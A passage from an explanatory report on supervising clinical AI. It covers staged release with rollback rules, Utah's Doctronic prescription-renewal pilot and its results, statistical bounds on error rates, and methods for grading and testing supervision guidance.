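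None of this is law, and the AMA represents the doctors the policy would protect. Even so, making hospitals responsible for tools they impose is a fair response to the objection about signatures, because a doctor who cannot refuse a tool has little control over it. In the AMA's 2026 survey, physicians ranked clear liability rules highest among the regulatory actions that would build their trust in AI.

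The policy has two weak points. First, protecting doctors who use a product "as intended" may not help them much if the instructions tell them to verify every output, because a doctor who misses an error has then arguably not used the product as intended, and she is to blame again. Second, protecting doctors who decline the software's advice might leave a patient's family with no claim against anyone. If the software correctly flags a collapsed lung, the doctor carelessly dismisses the flag, and the patient dies, the family would have no claim against the vendor because the product wasn't defective, and the law might also protect the doctor. A statute would need an exception for negligence.

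Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally favour making developers and vendors monitor AI systems, because many are too opaque for a hospital to find the flaws. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Courts may settle part of this dispute first. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies which design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

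The AMA and the FSMB also held a joint forum on accountability and published its proceedings on 12 November. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026) lists its priorities as modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce. A common position from the two bodies would probably carry more weight than the AMA's policy alone, because licensing boards can discipline doctors regardless of what the AMA says.

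A clinic doesn't have to wait for new laws to divide responsibility more fairly. It can put some of the division into its contract with the vendor and the rest into its own protocol:

> Under the contract, the vendor gives 30 days' written notice of any update that could change the drafts and carries liability insurance, and the clinic does not compensate the vendor for claims arising from faults in the product. Under the protocol, the clinic provides the review time and screen contents set out in the review clause, and does not discipline a nurse for missing an error when either was lacking.

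A small clinic may not have the bargaining power to get all of these terms, but it should at least understand the contract it has signed. It can use its incident reports to tell whether the protocol is working. If investigations repeatedly end with a reminder to staff to check more carefully, the clinic is blaming its nurses for faults in the tool or the staffing.

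## Deciding when supervision can be reduced

If staff have checked thousands of AI outputs and found little wrong, the hospital has reason to consider reducing supervision. But it has to decide how long a record it needs, which patients the record should cover, and what it will do if results later worsen. Under staged release, the hospital makes these decisions in advance. The AI gains independence one step at a time, and each step has entry conditions and a way to return to closer supervision.

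### Four stages, each with a way back

| Stage | Who checks the output | Entry condition | What sends the AI back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Nobody acts on it, and the team compares it with what clinicians did | The team has defined the use and graded its risk | It performs worse than ordinary care |
| Prior review of every case | A clinician, before it takes effect | The silent trial found no serious failure that reviewers would probably miss | A serious error reaches a patient, or reviewers miss too many planted errors |
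| Selective review | A clinician reads the cases that a rule picks out | Tests show that the rule picks out enough of the faulty cases | An audit finds too many errors among the unread cases |
| Autonomous use with audit | Staff read a sample afterwards | Checked cases show that serious errors are rarer than a limit the team set beforehand | One serious error, a software update or a new group of patients |

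The team should write down its limits before it sees any results, since a limit chosen afterwards tends to be one the AI has already met. Some uses should stay at prior review permanently. A hospital can skip a stage when others have already done the testing, as with the software that screens diabetic eye photographs.

When a hospital reduces supervision, it also learns about fewer of the AI's errors. Under prior review, it learns of every error its reviewers catch. If it moves to autonomous use and audits 5% of cases, it can find at most about one error in 20, at a time when errors have started to reach patients. A sensible audit therefore starts with a large share of cases and reduces that share over several months.

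After a hospital reduces supervision, anyone who finds a serious error should be able to restore full review at once, without waiting for a committee to meet. The hospital must also keep reviewers available. If it moves them to other jobs in the week it reduces supervision, it can't restore full review, even if its protocol requires it.

The AMA adopted the same general idea in its framework for AI agents, released on 13 October 2026. According to Kallur, its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." The framework gives health care providers four topics to work through:

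- **Function:** what the AI does, for which patients and in what setting.
- **Evidence and risk:** what shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails.
- **Authority and oversight:** what it may do, under what conditions, and who supervises it.
- **Accountability:** who answers for its risks and results.

The AMA wants providers to revisit the second and third topics often, because authority should change as the evidence does. The framework is not binding, and as Kallur summarises it, providers must decide for themselves how much evidence justifies how much authority. Utah has had to specify those amounts in numbers.

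### Utah's test of AI prescription renewal

Doctronic, a New York start-up, runs an AI system that questions patients online and renews their prescriptions. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily lift state rules for companies that want to test such products. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of the pilot. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and the state announced the pilot in January 2026. The federal regulator has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

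The AI may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it, but it may not start a drug or change a treatment plan. The agreement lists 192 products, including vitamin E, antidepressants, contraceptives, blood pressure tablets and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, and the company left out injectables. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. This seems inconsistent with the list, which includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests.

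A patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software then checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions, for a more recent dose or schedule. It asks the patient whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and overdue blood tests. The software passes the request to a physician licensed in Utah if the answers conflict, the case is complex or the dose has changed. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

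The agreement loosens supervision in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts describe the phases differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The list has nine classes, which would mean 2,250 reviews before release. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires it to check all of them. The state should settle both points publicly, because they affect how much evidence the pilot will produce.

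The agreement lacks two other parts of a staged release. It names what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. It lets the state end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but doesn't list any event that would return the AI to an earlier phase. If officials found a worrying pattern in phase three, they could order further safeguards, but they would have to decide then how serious a pattern justifies a return to full review.

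### Five months of results

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found possible vulnerabilities, though the office judged harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

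The state published results for the first five months in May. Fierce Healthcare gives them as percentages, and for every 1,000 requests they come to this:

| | Requests |
|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| The first physician agreed | 655 |
| The first physician wanted more information, but a second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Both physicians wanted more information | 22 |
| The AI passed the request to a physician | 280 |
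| The physician agreed that this was right | 193 |
| The physician thought it overcautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and a second physician reviewed only the disputed cases. The state also reports a figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it, so the second review could only raise the rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first physician approved, they would probably have questioned some of them.

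A more serious weakness is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to learn that a patient had fainted twice that month, the physician wouldn't know either, and the two would agree. The reviewers also work for Doctronic. Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state medical board, reports that an independent evaluation has begun and that physicians agree with the AI as often as with one another. This is a fair benchmark for agreement, but two physicians can agree on an unsafe renewal. When the AI and Doctronic's physicians disagreed, the company rated the risk to the patient as minor to moderate at worst.

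Fierce Healthcare reports that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch. A physician had therefore approved every renewal that patients received, so the results can't show how the AI performs without physician approval.

### What 250 clean cases can show

Suppose Utah's physicians finish phase one without finding a serious error. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If it is p, and each case is independent of the others, the chance of n cases in a row without a serious error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

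(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The last column below shows how likely a system that makes one serious error in every 500 cases is to produce the same clean record.

| Cases without a serious error | 95% upper bound | Chance that the one-in-500 system gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 61% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

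At 10,000 renewals a month, a system that makes one serious error in every 500 renewals would make 20 a month, yet it would pass a 250-case test more often than not. Phase two therefore provides stronger evidence than phase one, because the two together cover 1,250 patients. Phase three would be slow to reveal the problem, because a 5% audit would cover 500 renewals a month and would include no serious error in more than a third of months.

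The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only a third, as the doctors who reviewed message drafts did, 250 apparently clean cases support an upper bound of 3.6%:

3 ÷ (250 × 1/3) = 0.036

An overall bound is weak evidence about the riskiest patients. If ten of the first 250 take a blood thinner and all ten renewals are sound, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26% for that group. The 3/n approximation is too rough for so few cases. A hospital that wants to loosen supervision for blood thinners needs a few hundred cases involving them. Alternatively, it can keep prior review for blood thinners and loosen supervision for the other drugs.

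If reviewers find one serious error during the test, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, so a hospital with a limit of 0.1% would need about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000. The hospital must not simply restart the count and try again for 250 cases without a serious error. With two attempts, a system that makes a serious error in one in 500 cases passes 84% of the time, and with enough attempts it is almost certain to pass.

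The limit should depend on how often people make the same errors. If physicians made a serious error in one renewal in 1,000, the AI would need to handle about 3,000 renewals without a serious error to show with reasonable confidence that it was no worse. Some products will fall far short of this. The invented clinic's drafting tool makes 20 harmful errors in every 1,000 replies, so it would have less than a 1% chance of drafting 250 replies without one. The clinic can justify selective review by comparing the errors its nurses catch under each design, but it can't justify autonomous use.

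### Why Utah's doctors objected

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News (*Paging Dr. Algorithm*) that when a patient mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal, a clinician works out whether the drug caused it. The AI does ask about new symptoms, so his doubt is whether it can judge the answers.

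The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) gives three reasons: a physician was reviewing every renewal, medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and patients must see a physician at regular intervals. The first reason applies only to phase one, and the board was objecting largely to what comes after it.

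A dispensing record lists the drugs that pharmacies supplied, but it doesn't show declining kidney function, a new pregnancy or a hospital's recent decision to stop a drug. The policy memorandum, which followed two weeks later, concedes that this information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers, but recommends against making access to the patient's health record compulsory. Instead, Doctronic would have to suggest that patients share their record or have a free telehealth visit, and note the reason if they decline. The office argues that a strict rule would exclude people with no regular doctor, and that the riskiest drugs are already off the list.

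It then proposes new conditions for several drugs that are still on the list:

| Drug | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill, and require a physician visit at about 90 days |
| Prednisone, a steroid | Never renew a short course automatically, and require a visit at 60 days for long-term use |
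| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at 90 days |

These are good conditions, and they mostly justify the board's complaint that the state should have asked it first. The state has since told the board that one drug, presumably flecainide, is off the list.

Some objections concern notification and liability. The doctor who first prescribed the drug gets no alert when the AI renews it, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), although the renewal appears in Surescripts. The memorandum also found that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wants both provisions removed for renewals, and the state says the company has since updated its terms.

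TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises a commentary by Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, who worries about scope creep, in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted product without the scrutiny applied at the start. Utah's programme is already widening. Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, reports that other companies in the programme are moving into first prescriptions for acne, and the state has asked the board to help assess about 40 further proposals. A first prescription requires a diagnosis, so a good record on renewals would be weak evidence that AI can issue one safely. Each new function should therefore start again at the first stage.

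### Should an AI system train like a junior doctor?

Medical graduates pass examinations, work for years under supervision, and do more alone as their seniors come to trust them. Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard propose something similar for generative AI. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* that a model would sit certification examinations, practise under expert clinicians much as residents do, and be recertified over time. The FDA or a new national board could certify models and withdraw certification. Utah's slides list a "digital residency" among four long-term options for regulating medical AI.

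The proposal addresses a real problem, because nobody can test every conversation a general model might have before it goes on sale. Doctors can't be tested exhaustively either, so the medical profession examines a sample of a doctor's knowledge and then watches her work. Patel and Blumenthal are right not to offer physician certification as a literal blueprint, because the analogy fails in several places.

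Exam results are weaker evidence of clinical competence for a model than for a medical graduate. A graduate who passes her finals almost certainly also knows when a patient looks ill and will ask for help when she needs it, so examiners don't test for these abilities. A model can score higher than the graduate and still renew a drug without checking why the patient has stopped answering in full sentences.

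A model can also change overnight. A doctor's competence usually changes slowly, so it makes sense to recertify her every few years. But when a vendor replaces the model behind a product, the hospital in effect has a new trainee to assess. If recertification after every update requires 3,000 checked cases and a service handles 1,000 a week, each update means three weeks of full review, and a service with monthly updates would be under full review most of the time. A hospital that hopes to loosen supervision should therefore ask the vendor for a fixed version and infrequent updates.

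A model's error can also reach many more patients than a doctor's. A doctor who wrongly believes that two drugs are safe together may have five patients a year who take both. If a model makes the same error while serving 100,000 patients, and one in 1,000 takes both drugs, it will put 100 people at risk within a few months. Supervised practice could easily miss the error, since there is a 78% chance that none of the first 250 patients takes both drugs. The 3/n rule does not protect against this either, because it covers only the average error rate across all cases, and the model may fail every patient who takes one rare combination.

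Scale also has advantages. Testers can write 10,000 artificial cases, far more than any trainee could sit, include every dangerous combination they can think of, and rerun them all after each update. A developer can also fix an error for every patient at once, whereas a hospital has to correct its doctors one at a time. A residency for AI would need both supervised work on real patients, to find the failures nobody had imagined, and a large bank of artificial cases, to find the rare ones.

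Licensing also works partly because a doctor who is tired and tempted to skip a check knows she could lose her licence, and with it her career. A model has no career to lose, so any such pressure has to fall on the company that sells it.

### The case for moving faster

People who want less supervision argue that waiting also harms patients. The policy memorandum cites estimates that Americans' failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year and costs $100–300 billion. It also says that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the AI could handle an eligible request in minutes.

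The 125,000 deaths overstate what faster renewals could prevent. People stop taking medicines because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness, and a quick renewal helps with none of these. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting the prescription, a figure that includes patients who can't afford the drug. But delay can be very dangerous for an individual patient. Someone who runs out of clopidogrel soon after getting a stent in a heart artery risks a clot in the stent. Clopidogrel is also one of the drugs for which the state wants more checks, and either a careless renewal or a delayed one could be fatal.

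The state also argues that critics hold the AI to a standard that ordinary care doesn't meet. In many practices, a covering doctor works through a queue of refill requests with little review of each. Utah already lets a pharmacist supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed. The state admits in the memorandum that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and may know her.

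A third argument for reducing supervision is that it saves reviewers' time. Chevon Rariy, who sits on the FDA's digital health advisory committee, told Craven that it isn't realistic to ask exhausted clinicians to audit every AI output, though she still wants human oversight. In phase one, Utah's physicians review every request, so the AI saves them no reviews. If the AI escalated requests at the same rate in phase three, they would review about a third of the total, or 280 escalated requests and 36 to 72 others per 1,000.

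These arguments are good reasons not to let a pilot run longer than it needs to, but they don't justify skipping stages. A hospital can speed up a staged release by enrolling more patients. It can also reduce supervision first where delay does the most harm and an error does the least. For many drugs, a 30-day renewal while the patient waits for an appointment would provide most of the benefit and limit how long any mistake could last.

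### Decisions to keep with people

Some doctors think certain decisions should stay with people however good AI becomes. Tyroch (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, proposed that the AMA draft model laws under which AI could not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. Her resolution would also stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers", which would rule out Utah's digital residency. The Texas Medical Association brought a similar position to the AMA, which then adopted a policy that AI tools for diagnosis, prescribing and similar functions must be part of a physician-led team, according to the association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

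Under existing AMA policy, which Tyroch reprints, medical decisions should have a qualified human in the loop "with few exceptions". The policy defines that person as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. The greater the potential harm, the earlier in the patient's care the physician should use her own judgment. The policy also forbids AI to generate communications on a physician's behalf without her final review. By that standard, the invented clinic could not send unread replies in a doctor's name, however rare errors became.

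The American Medical Association's (AMA) August framework explains which responsibilities physicians would keep. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) includes the heading "An Enduring Scope of Practice". The Digital Medicine Society's *Defining the Physician’s Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* lists five enduring responsibilities, including preserving trust through human connection and demonstrating and promoting clinical judgment.

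This position combines two claims that a hospital should treat differently. The first is that AI is less safe without a physician. Evidence can test this claim, and under the AMA's October framework, authority should change as the evidence does. The "few exceptions" allow for such changes, so the AMA's texts are compatible, though only barely. The second claim is that patients are owed a human decision on some matters even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. No number of error-free cases could refute this claim, because it isn't about errors.

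The second claim seems weak for the renewal of a blood pressure tablet, where most patients want the right drug promptly. It is much stronger for a decision to stop life support or to detain a patient in a psychiatric ward. The family or the patient then needs someone who can explain the decision, hear objections and reconsider, and reasonable people disagree about what the right answer is. Physicians have a financial interest in keeping decisions, just as Doctronic has in taking them over, so a hospital should ask patients before it draws up its own list. The list should be short and give a reason for each entry, so that nobody later mistakes a decision of principle for a gap in the evidence and runs another pilot to close it.

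## Testing the guidance before it takes effect

Suppose a hospital drafts a rule requiring a radiologist to open every film within thirty minutes of its collapsed-lung software flagging it. Before the rule takes effect, the hospital needs to know whether the software is accurate on its own patients, whether opening flagged films that quickly helps them, and whether staff can follow the rule at 3 a.m., when one radiologist covers two sites. A good result on one question doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. The software could find 95% of collapsed lungs while the night radiologist takes two hours to open the films. Staff could also follow the rule perfectly without helping patients, if the emergency doctors had already spotted the collapsed lungs.

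Accuracy studies test the software, while evidence grading, expert consensus and guideline appraisal help to judge the recommendation. The hospital has to try the protocol with its own staff to find out whether it works.

### Grading the evidence with GRADE

Many guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). The panel chooses the outcomes that matter to patients, gathers the studies on each, and rates its certainty about the effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies had weak methods, disagreed with one another, covered patients or outcomes other than those the guideline addresses (indirectness), or recorded too few events (imprecision), or if studies with unfavourable results seem to have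 gone unpublished. It can raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when the effect is very large.

A panel rates its certainty about each outcome separately. The American gastroenterologists had 41 randomised trials of polyp-detection software, but their certainty about its effect on cancers and deaths was very low because none of the trials counted them. After rating the outcomes, a panel weighs its certainty, the balance of benefit and harm, what patients value, and often cost, then makes a strong recommendation, a weak one, or none.

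A GRADE panel would probably rate the evidence for requiring a nurse to read every AI draft as very low certainty. The closest evidence is the simulation in which 20 doctors missed two thirds of the errors in faulty drafts. It is indirect, because the readers were doctors, not nurses, and the patients weren't real. It is imprecise, because there were only four errors. It also had no group that sent the drafts unread, so it can't show how much harm the reading prevented.

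A very low certainty rating wouldn't be a reason to drop the review, because it means that the panel doesn't know how much the review helps. GRADE allows a strong recommendation on poor evidence in a few situations, such as when the alternative could be catastrophic. Panels can also issue an ungraded "good practice statement" when no reasonable person would do the opposite. Recording which software version produced each result would qualify, but requiring a clinician to review every output shouldn't, even though it sounds just as obvious, because the review can take a hundred hours a month and its effect is uncertain. If a guideline presents the review as common sense, people may see no need to test it.

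Software updates make indirectness worse, because a trial of last year's version is only indirect evidence about this year's, even if the new version is more accurate.

### What 117 experts agreed on

Where trials are scarce, panels often use the Delphi method. Experts answer the same questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again until their views settle. Answering separately keeps the most senior person from deciding the result. A "modified" Delphi adds discussion.

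FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for people who develop and deploy healthcare AI, came out of a modified Delphi that lasted 24 months. Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues (2025), in *FUTURE-AI*, describe eight rounds:

| Round | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six groups of three, from European projects on medical imaging | 55 draft recommendations |
| 2 | 72 members, by online survey | 22 recommendations and 16 disputed points |
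| 3 | The same 72 | 30 recommendations, now for all of healthcare |
| 4 and 5 | The same 72 | Separate ratings for research tools and deployable tools, then a draft paper |
| 6 | 44 experts from outside the group | A list of unclear or disputed wording |
| 7 | Four online meetings | Agreement on the remaining disputes |
| 8 | 117 members from 50 countries, by vote | All 30 approved, each with under 5% disagreement |

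The process helped to produce the impressive agreement of above 95%. Most of the voters had already spent several rounds revising the text. The final group included only some of the 44 outsiders, and those who disliked the result could have stayed away. The organisers had also discarded the recommendations that drew considerable criticism in the round 2 survey, and most of these named a specific method.

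General wording is easier to agree on but harder to follow. Lekadir and colleagues recommend that developers establish mechanisms for human–AI interaction and oversight. They explain that people should be able to overrule the AI and that the mechanisms should suit each use. A clinic whose nurses read all 1,000 drafts and a clinic whose nurses read 300 could both claim to comply. Such general wording is reasonable for a guideline that covers everything from genomics to surgery, but somebody else has to write the specific supervision rule.

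Proposals that a panel rejects can be as useful to a hospital as those it adopts. One FUTURE-AI draft recommended that third parties conduct the clinical evaluations. The experts dropped this recommendation because they considered it impractical at scale, particularly where resources are limited. Their decision was about feasibility and does not show that a developer's own evaluation is as trustworthy as an independent one. A hospital that can get an independent evaluation should still prefer it.

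A hospital can run a small Delphi, for instance on the AI-written discharge summary, which one published scheme puts in its lowest risk tier and another in its second highest. Ten staff members would independently score the severity of the worst credible failure, discuss the spread and score again. If the scores still run from 4 to 9, either the definition of the use is too vague or the staff disagree about what could happen to the patient. The team shouldn't settle on 6.5, because an average would hide either problem.

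### Ireland's evidence review and consultation

By contrast, Ireland's Health Information and Quality Authority (HIQA), which sets standards for health and social care, published national guidance on AI in July 2026 (O'Shea, 2026, *HIQA publishes first national guidance on AI in healthcare*). The guidance is based on four principles (accountability, a human rights-based approach, safety and wellbeing, and responsiveness) and gives examples of how staff can uphold each one.

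HIQA began preparing the guidance with a literature search in March 2025. Its *Evidence review to inform the development of National Guidance* (2026) covers 55 sources, including research papers and documents from professional bodies, regulators, patient organisations and industry. HIQA's staff sorted the ideas in these sources into 12 themes, such as transparency, privacy, and human agency and oversight, and matched the themes to the four principles. HIQA says it also used a public scoping consultation, focus groups, expert interviews and a public consultation on the draft to develop the guidance.

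"Evidence" in HIQA's review means something different from what it means in GRADE. HIQA set out to collect concepts and guidance, so its review shows what other bodies recommend, but not whether services that follow such recommendations harm fewer patients. The review also reports how many sources mention each concept. These counts should be interpreted carefully because writers on AI ethics borrow heavily from one another, and forty documents that call for human oversight could rest on a handful of original arguments.

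The search was sixteen months old when the guidance came out. That gap hardly matters for a principle such as transparency, but it would matter a great deal for a rule about who reads a mammogram, because the final results of the Swedish screening trial appeared during that time.

Consultation is better for finding out whether people could work with the guidance. HIQA's *Public consultation on draft National Guidance for the Responsible and Safe use* gave staff, patients, families and carers six weeks to comment on the draft. The Medical Protection Society welcomed the draft in *AI guidance for healthcare providers must be clear and accessible to all* (2026), but asked HIQA to make it workable for small community services and dental practices as well as hospitals. Authors who all work in large organisations could easily overlook that need. But respondents to a consultation are self-selected,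 and they are predicting how the guidance will work. A nurse may expect two minutes to be enough to check each AI draft, then find that it isn't when forty are waiting.

### Scoring a guideline with AGREE II

A hospital that is deciding whether to adopt somebody else's guideline can check how carefully its authors made it. The usual instrument is AGREE II, the second version of the Appraisal of Guidelines for Research and Evaluation. At least two appraisers, and preferably four, score 23 items from 1 to 7. The items fall into six domains: scope and purpose, stakeholder involvement, rigour of development, clarity of presentation, applicability, and editorial independence. Each domain gets its own percentage:

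(points given − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

The applicability domain has four items. They ask whether the guideline describes barriers to its use, offers tools or advice for putting it into practice, considers the resources it would take, and provides criteria for auditing compliance. Suppose a guideline says that a clinician must review every AI output, but is silent on staff time and on how anyone would check. Two appraisers give it 20 points in all for the four items, where the lowest possible total is 8 and the highest 56:

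(20 − 8) ÷ (56 − 8) = 25%

The same guideline might score 90% for clarity because its instructions to clinicians are unambiguous. Averaging the two scores would make it look passable. AGREE II has no official pass mark, so the hospital should look first at the domain most relevant to its decision, such as applicability for a rule that will take up nurses' time, or editorial independence for a guideline whose authors advise AI companies.

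A high score shows that the authors worked carefully and reported their methods, but not that their conclusions are right. The three panels on polyp-detection software could all score well on rigour, although they reached three different conclusions. Good advice can also score poorly. A two-page safety notice written the week after a death would fail several domains, but it might still be the most important thing a hospital reads that year.

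### What a trial of supervision rules would compare

Several of the published risk tiers, including those for intensive care, are based on their authors' judgment and have not been tested in trials. In *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, Shankar, Lim and Xu (2026) reviewed 27 studies of mental-health chatbots and proposed three tiers of supervision, which they call "author-derived" and not a finding of the review. They want implementation trials before any clinical guideline adopts the tiers. Little such work exists in their field; only two of the 27 studies reported on evaluating how a service introduced its chatbot.

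Most trials of clinical AI compare care with the AI to care without it, which helps a hospital decide whether to use the tool at all. To learn how closely to supervise it, researchers would have to keep the tool the same and vary the supervision. In the invented clinic, one group of nurses would read every draft and another would read only the riskiest 300. A third group would write the replies without AI, because both AI arrangements might be worse than the old one.

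The researchers should randomise whole clinics, or whole weeks within a clinic, since a nurse can't change her habits from one message to the next. The main outcome would be harmful errors per 1,000 replies sent, judged by clinicians who don't know which group a reply came from. Poursoltan and colleagues advise measuring process and unintended effects alongside outcomes, which here would mean nurses' hours and patients' waiting times. A rule that prevents errors but delays every reply by three days may do more harm than good.

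The difficulty is that the trial would have to be very large. In the earlier calculation, 8.0 harmful errors per 1,000 replies reached patients under full review and 7.2 under selective review with more careful nurses. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about 185,000 replies in each of the two groups. The clinic would take seven years to produce them, and someone would have to judge each one.

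Planted errors make the problem manageable because the researchers know where each one is. Distinguishing a 60% catch rate from an 80% one takes about 80 planted errors per group. If errors stay as rare as they are in the clinic (one in 50 drafts under full review and one in 19 under selective review), nurses would read about 4,000 drafts in the full-review group and 1,500 in the selective-review group. At the reading times assumed earlier, that would take roughly 300 hours, which a few clinics could share. Differences between nurses would raise that number somewhat. The test would measure only the catch rate, so errors in drafts that nobody reads would need a separate count. Nurses who know they are in a simulation may also try harder than usual.

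Poursoltan and colleagues list weaker designs for services that can't randomise, including a staggered introduction across sites and a comparison with the trend before the change. Another, regression discontinuity, suits selective review unusually well because it compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it. The drafts that the scoring tool ranks 290th to 300th are about as risky as those it ranks 301st to 310th, but nurses read only the first set. If fewer harmful errors reach patients from that set, the nurses' review is the likely reason. The clinic would have to pool many weeks of data to see a difference, and the result would apply only to drafts near the cut-off.

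### Four tests at the site

A hospital can't wait for such trials, but it can test its own protocol in stages, starting where no patient is at risk. American radiologists now have a professional standard for part of this testing. The American College of Radiology (ACR) approved a practice parameter for imaging AI at its 2026 annual meeting, together with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). The vote apparently took place in early May, based on a post by the society (SIIM, 2026). Members of both bodies could comment on a draft until late September 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR issues draft of AI practice parameters, technical standards*.

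In its announcement, the American College of Radiology tells practices to set up a governance group, keep an inventory of their AI tools and versions, test tools locally before deployment, monitor performance afterwards and define stop rules. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for radiology departments, follows a similar sequence: an offline test on the institution's own data, a limited trial, full deployment and continuing surveillance. A careful hospital would also run a silent trial and a simulation between the offline test and the limited trial.

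Local acceptance testing checks whether a system performs well enough at the site that will use it. For the collapsed-lung software, the hospital could pull 100 stored films that show a pneumothorax and 300 that don't, and write down the pass mark before running the software on them. If the software flags 94 of the 100, its true sensitivity on such films is probably between 88% and 97%. The sample should include difficult films, such as those of intensive-care patients lying flat, in whom the air is harder to see. Old reports are an unreliable standard for scoring the results. If a radiologist missed a collapsed lung, the film is labelled normal, so a correct flag counts as a false alarm. A second radiologist should therefore review every film on which the software and the report disagree.

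Lekadir and colleagues rate local validation "highly recommended", their higher rating, for any tool meant for patient care. If performance drops at the new site, they want the model recalibrated and tested again. A hospital usually can't recalibrate a commercial product itself, so it would have to ask the vendor to do it, narrow the use or turn the product down.

In a silent trial, the AI runs on live cases but its outputs stay hidden from those giving care. This exposes problems that tests on stored cases can't, such as films that reach the software an hour late or blood results in the wrong units. Poursoltan and colleagues also use silent trials to estimate how many alerts staff would face. Suppose a deterioration score wrongly raises an alarm for only 1% of stable readings. A hospital that scores 400 patients every hour would produce 9,600 readings a day and up to 96 false alarms, which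 nurses would soon learn to ignore.

For a text generator, the silent trial also supplies the baseline that the invented clinic lacks, which is how often its nurses make harmful errors. Nurses write their replies as usual while the tool, out of sight, drafts answers to the same messages. Clinicians then judge both sets of replies without knowing which is which, and the clinic learns how often the nurses and the tool each make a harmful error.

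Before a silent trial starts, the team should decide how long it will run and what to do if the hidden output reveals a danger. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day, with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in 1.2% of them, needs about twelve weeks to see 100 cases. If a researcher comparing results later sees that the software flagged a collapsed lung that the radiologist missed, she can't keep quiet to protect the study. The plan should specify whom she calls, and the team should count these calls, since each one changes the care that it is measuring.

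Poursoltan and colleagues point out that even a successful silent trial can't show whether patients do better once staff act on the outputs, because staff don't see the outputs during the trial.

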